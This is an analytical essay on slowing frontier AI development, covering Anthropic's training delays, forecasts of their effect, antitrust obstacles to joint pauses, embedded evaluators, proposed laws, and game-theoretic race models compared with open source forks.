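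In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticised the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop.

### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that if Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would be postponed by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland (2026) published the figure on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but thought it was slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with help from existing models, so most of the work that leads to later models continues.

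A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's own model, shows why the figure can be so small. Suppose the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one. If it arrives 42 days late, researchers do 42 days' work at the old speed. The same work would have taken 39.6 days at the new speed, so they have lost 2.4 days. If the speedup were 50%, they would have lost 14 days. The effect of a delay depends heavily on how much the late model would have sped up research.

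Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the wait applies again and again. Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lifland gave estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
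|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, assumptions he called generous. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it continues throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. All these figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

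The estimate of two to three days also leaves out some possible benefits of the training delay. If the delayed model turned out to be dangerous, the delay could postpone the danger from that model by up to six weeks. Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training. Better protection against theft could be worth having even if capabilities arrived on the same day, but nobody outside the company can yet say how much Anthropic's security and alignment improved in that time.

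Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated that using at most 15% of computing power to make models more capable would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by about a year. A company that accepted this limit alone would quickly fall behind, so the measures that would cause the longest delays are also the hardest to adopt unless rivals adopt them too.

### Attempts to slow down together

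In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about controlling the speed of AI development. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for doing this, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and Jain both signed it and that Anthropic endorsed it as a company.

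*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. But public agreement that everyone should slow down does not settle what each company should stop doing, or when.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity generally goes with a more capable model. Developers would promise not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training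 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that developers could game the limit. For instance, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z" and so predicted ordinary text badly. They still thought the limit would be useful alongside other measures.

Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, so any such promise between competitors raises a legal problem. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*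 (September 2026).

Similar public statements don't prove that companies made an agreement, since each may have reached its view independently. But the suit gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks. A company can pause alone without this legal risk, but it may fall behind its rivals. A joint pause would reduce that disadvantage but is more likely to bring a lawsuit.

A formal exemption from antitrust law might let companies use safety as an excuse to limit competition. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed an exemption. They welcomed guidance from regulators, which could tell companies what they may discuss while keeping them subject to the law.

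### Evaluators inside the companies

A company is more likely to hold back if it can trust that its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic's conditional promises depend on strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, and press releases are poor evidence. In October 2026 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

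OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already shown that an outside group can report facts a company might find awkward. According to ABC News, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. Without such access, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's account of whether it was slowing down.

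The order of events fits Amodei's claim that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice soon afterward. But he had also urged the whole industry to accept embedded evaluators, and a White House accord recommended similar steps, so OpenAI may have acted for reasons other than competition.

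Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the hiring effect exists but doubts that it makes up for the harm. To influence other companies most, Anthropic has to stay near the front, and its presence there encourages them to develop more capable models faster. He also considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so rivals that matched those standards would still not be safe enough.

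### Laws that bind every developer

A law can require all competing companies to slow down at once without an agreement between them. Existing laws do much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic handles its duties under the law in a separate document, so not every promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy has legal force.

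The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a US law that would go further. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Anthropic had already planned to publish a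 policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Karpf, who also wants regulation, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company equally would tend to keep the leader ahead, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

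Lifland supported most of Amodei's principles, including the government's power to block models, although he expected disputes over which models were too dangerous. His main disagreement was about China. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrived. But by Amodei's own figures, US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a US law alone probably couldn't gain two years without giving up that lead. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they learn from American models. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that an authoritarian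 state would build the most powerful AI first.

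## Which lessons from forks apply to AI developers

Competition has loosened some AI safety commitments, much as it loosened cautious rules at GCC and Node.js. But the leading AI companies don't give their work away, so explanations drawn from open source software may not apply to them.

### Staff who can leave

A fork was most dangerous to a project that relied on people it couldn't keep. AI companies rely heavily on researchers whom their rivals would like to hire, so they have reason to take threats to leave seriously. However, the developers who forked GCC to create EGCS could copy all of its code, while a researcher who quits an AI company loses access to its models, data and computers. The company loses talent and perhaps reputation, but the departure doesn't create a rival by itself.

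Staff can also object from inside the company. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders describes objecting and later leaving at OpenAI, where he worked on AI alignment teams for three years. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model that it knew posed a "Critical" risk, the highest level. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the top two risk levels unless it could reduce the risk, and the company made that promise. He later resigned because he had lost trust in its leaders, and many or all of the others who had spoken up in that discussion left too.

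A rule can be easier to keep when its critics leave, but at OpenAI some of the rule's defenders left. Saunders adds that OpenAI gave departing employees agreements under which they could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped this policy after it became public. An open source project has no comparable way to keep its former developers quiet.

Employees of different companies can also complain together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter, stated that each company was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". A manager can't easily dismiss such a letter by saying that people at rival companies disagree. But the letter did not threaten resignations.

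### What rivals can copy

AI companies can learn from one another's published research and through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation can transfer abilities without the original developer's safeguards, because filters that run outside a model don't come with its answers. A permissive rival could then benefit as FFmpeg did when it merged code that Libav had reviewed, without doing the reviewing itself. But Saunders points out that a company that catches up by copying may not be able to overtake. FFmpeg overtook Libav because it also produced a great deal of its own work.

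Cautious companies want their rivals to copy their safety research, but *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that reckless developers may have financial reasons to reject even convincing research. Others may adopt it and then take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests training with human feedback as a possible example, because it makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

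A rule requiring AI companies to publish their discoveries about capabilities would resemble copyleft. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models identical companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If they all had to publish every such discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the slow pace that is best for them as a group. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read whatever they publish. Some discoveries would also be dangerous to publish.

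### Customers as enforcers

Bitcoin's size limit held because users' own software rejected oversized blocks. Customers could do something similar by refusing products from careless AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a careful developer competing with a careless one that works *s* times as fast. If customers discover the carelessness, the careful developer gets the whole market. Otherwise it gets 1/(*s* + 1) of it. Either way, it pays for its precautions. With *s* = 3, the careful developer gets a quarter of the market if customers never find out, but an average of 62.5% if they find out half the time.

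A Bitcoin node can enforce the block size limit just by measuring each block, but few customers can judge whether an AI model is safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares these customers to airline passengers, who can't inspect a plane's software. Customers could wait to see which models fail, but that doesn't help if the failure is catastrophic. Reports from embedded evaluators could give large customers something simple to check. Even then, customers have no control over models that a company uses only for its own research, and Anthropic expects some of the most serious risks to come from that kind of use.

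### Narrower rules and slower release lines

The FSF's exception for plugins was narrow, but it covered the case the FSF feared, a closed optimiser attached to GCC. The new promises to delay in Anthropic's February 2026 revision do not cover a close race with a careless rival, when competition is most likely to weaken safeguards. A developer that narrows a rule should first check whether the new version covers the most likely form of the danger.

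Separate release lines are easier to apply to AI. A company can give a new model to selected testers while the public uses an older one, just as Node.js maintains a long-term support version alongside its newest one. This works well for faults that mainly affect the customer, because each customer can decide how much risk to accept. It works less well against misuse, because the victims of a cyberattack have no say in which model the attacker uses.

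### Where AI differs from software

An unsafe model may harm people who have no dealings with its developer. Askell and colleagues illustrate the problem with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because they don't bear its full cost. A cautious rule is therefore more necessary when outsiders are at risk, but also less likely to survive competition.

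Mistakes in software were often reversible. GCC's users could try EGCS for twenty months, and the two projects could then merge and tighten their tests. Merging two AI companies would not take back published weights or undo an engineered pandemic. Letting both sides try their approach is therefore a much worse way to settle a dispute over AI safety, at least where the harm would be permanent.

Secrecy protects cautious rules in one respect, since nobody can legally copy a leading closed model and remove its safeguards. But it prevents a cautious group from starting with the best existing model and showing that stricter rules work. Such a group has to raise enough money to build its own model, and its investors will expect products.

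Training a leading model takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so few companies can compete. A rule for AI therefore needs the agreement of far fewer people than one for open source software, where any programmer can start a rival project. But each company also matters more, and a single refusal can defeat a voluntary agreement.

Finally, governments can bind every developer in their territory, which no foundation or maintainer could do in the software cases. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure are the main reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. They also warn that AI companies can move to another country, so national rules may only move the problem abroad.

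### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of why competition reduces caution. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A larger *µ* makes skill matter more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
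- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *εes*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

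*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they choose complete safety.

The result changes if everyone knows everyone's capability. Let the leader be ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when

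*s* = Δ/*e*

so this is the safest the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.4 allows 0.8. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this result.

Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and *µ* = *e* = 1, the average risk rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know their capabilities. Outside evaluators aren't necessarily harmful, because they can report on a company's safeguards as well as its capabilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* also points out that a company may take extra risks because it overestimates a rival, an error that better information would correct.

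The model does not account for harm to outsiders and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, assumes that a disaster hurts all the competing firms equally. A developer that expected outsiders to bear most of the harm would have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

### When safety gets cheaper

Robert Trager and colleagues use the safety-performance tradeoff model to study whether better safety research makes AI safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a company can use a breakthrough to make its current model safer or to build a more capable model at the same risk. Competition favours building the more capable model and can cancel the whole safety benefit. But if a company has already pushed performance so far that going further would be prohibitively expensive, it can't convert the breakthrough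 into performance, so its models become safer. Small advances in safety may therefore help least among companies that are already fairly careful.

A related model, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, has explicit formulas. Each company spends an amount of computing power *x* on performance and *y* on safety:

*P* = *B* × *x*^*β*

*S* = *A* × *y*^*α* / *P*^*θ*

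*P* is performance, and *S* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so *S* = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe.

A company's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance. Its expected payoff is

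*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*)

where *σ* is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, *d* is what a disaster would cost the company and *r* is the price of computing power.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half and *θ* is 2. If a company quadruples its spending on both performance and safety, performance doubles but *S* halves. If the odds of avoiding a disaster were four to one, they fall to two to one, and the probability of avoiding it drops from 80% to 67%, although the company still spends the same share on safety.

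This affects whether a government could make a disaster less likely by making chips more expensive. Jensen and colleagues find that, when the companies are identical, a higher price reduces the risk only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If *θ* is smaller, cheaper chips would be safer. The paper uses different values of *θ* but doesn't measure it for real models, so it can't settle which policy is right.

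### When companies can trust each other

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when companies would cooperate on safety. They considered two companies that can each be careful or careless:

| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **This company is careful** | *a* | *b* |
| **This company is careless** | *c* | *d* |

If the company thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful too when

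*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

More trust (a higher *p*) usually helps, as does a larger reward for joint caution, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, or a worse outcome when both are careless.

But trust alone isn't always enough to make a company careful. Suppose a careful company gets *a* = 4 if the other company is careful and *b* = 0 if it isn't, while a careless company gets *c* = 5 or *d* = 2 in the same two cases. If *p* is the chance that the other company will be careful, being careful is worth 4*p* and being careless is worth 3*p* + 2. Being careless is worth more even if the other company is certain to be careful. A fine of 2 for carelessness lowers its value to 3*p*, so being careful is worth more if there is any chance that the other company will be careful.

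Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish carelessness later, which makes cooperation easier. Very fast progress would weaken this effect, because there might not be a later opportunity to punish it.

Askell and colleagues contrast two attempts at industry self-regulation, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the more successful Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. They suggest that the institute works better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, looks more like the chemical programme. Gan writes that it calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

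### How much one company's pause delays the frontier

Suppose the leading company is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *D* months, while the rival continues at its normal pace. The leader reaches the next dangerous capability *D* months later than it would have, and the rival reaches it *L* months after the leader's original date. The pause therefore delays the capability's first appearance by at most the smaller of *L* and *D*. If *L* is three months, a six-month pause delays it by at most three months.

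If several rivals exist, it matters which of them join. Suppose rivals A, B and C are two, four and nine months behind the leader, and the pause lasts six months:

| Who pauses | Who arrives first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | A | 2 months |
| Leader, B and C | A | 2 months |
| Leader and A | B | 4 months |
| Leader, A and B | Leader | 6 months |

Getting B and C to join a pause achieves nothing if A keeps going. A pause can gain no more time than the leader's lead over the closest company that doesn't pause. If C were Chinese and the others American, a US law could impose a two-year pause on the first three companies and still gain only nine months.

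A company can also use each month of its lead only once. If it is three months ahead and pauses for two, it has one month left, so its next pause can gain at most one more month.

The calculation assumes that rivals don't react. If they rely on copying the leader, they will slow down when it does, and the delay could exceed *L*. They might also speed up. In Gan's main scenario they slow down, but only partly. Three companies each devote 50% of their computing power to making models more capable, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one cuts its share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to 0.06%, the probability would fall to 6%. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration rather than estimating them from data, but the gap between one company's restraint and a common rule is large in all the cases he reports.

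*L* is also hard to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to three times plausible. If the speed did double, a rival that hasn't sped up would need six months to do the work behind a three-month lead.

### Anthropic as a fork of OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. They took their knowledge but not OpenAI's models, so Anthropic isn't a fork in the strict sense. It resembles one because people who disagreed with an organisation left to do similar work under their own rules. Like Libav, it began as the stricter side.

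There is some evidence that Anthropic raised standards at other AI developers. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's framework followed in May 2024. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in accepting embedded evaluators. But Saunders's account shows that OpenAI's own staff fought for one of the Preparedness Framework's main promises, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

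In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei also said that Anthropic delayed releasing its first model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it might have appeared around September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By the calculation above, Anthropic's delay postponed the first widely available chatbot of this kind by less than three months. But it did show that a company could hold back a valuable product and still succeed.

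On the other side, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition among AI companies is "driving a race to the bottom". One of its examples is OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control future superhuman AI. Outsiders can't show that Anthropic caused that decision, but Anthropic did add a strong competitor. In Gan's scenario, adding a third company raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, because each company has more to gain by hurrying. However, Gan assumes that all the companies are equally careful, which Anthropic's founders would dispute.

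Whether Anthropic's caution makes AI development safer may depend on how much more careful it is than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a company usually reduces the risk if it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increases the risk if it takes safety only somewhat more seriously. Investors and employees who choose Anthropic for its caution in effect subsidise it. On this evidence, Anthropic probably raised the standard of other companies' written policies. It is much less clear whether it made AI development safer overall, especially since it has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do.

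### Designing a rule that can survive

A cautious rule for AI is more likely to survive if it is strict only about steps that nobody can reverse and lets developers take other steps quickly. Node.js could accept changes easily because its developers could still remove them before a release. For AI, the steps that need strict approval would include publishing weights and using a much more capable model to build its successors. Developers could still test and improve existing models without waiting for that approval.

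The rule also needs enough people to carry it out. OpenSSL had enough after Heartbleed, but Libav did not. An AI company that promises a full safety assessment before each release should therefore hire assessors as fast as it hires the researchers who build its models.

A company that promises to pause should specify which rivals must also pause and what evidence would show that they have. For example, it might promise to stop for three months if its two closest competitors do the same and outside evaluators confirm it. Fudan University describes a report that takes this approach by proposing a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together under effective verification. The company loses little if the others refuse, and its promise gives each of them a reason to agree. But the promise doesn't restrain a competitor that never agrees, so it can't replace a law.

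### Is software the right comparison?

The best objection to drawing lessons for AI developers from forks is that forks depend on everyone's right to copy the code, which the leading AI companies don't grant. Without that right, there is only ordinary competition between firms, which people have studied for much longer in industries such as medicine and nuclear power. Those industries can also harm people who aren't their customers, the harm can be irreversible, and governments can stop a product. Someone drafting an AI law would probably learn more from drug approval than from forks such as io.js.

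That objection is largely right about laws for closed models. It is weaker for open-weight models, which people copy and modify, and for voluntary rules that no regulator enforces. Open source projects also argued about their rules on public mailing lists, so anyone can compare the reasons people gave with what they did next, which is rarely possible with a private company. But none of the six disputes involved a danger that could kill many people, so they can show how a rule loses support, but not how people would behave if they believed abandoning it might cause a catastrophe.
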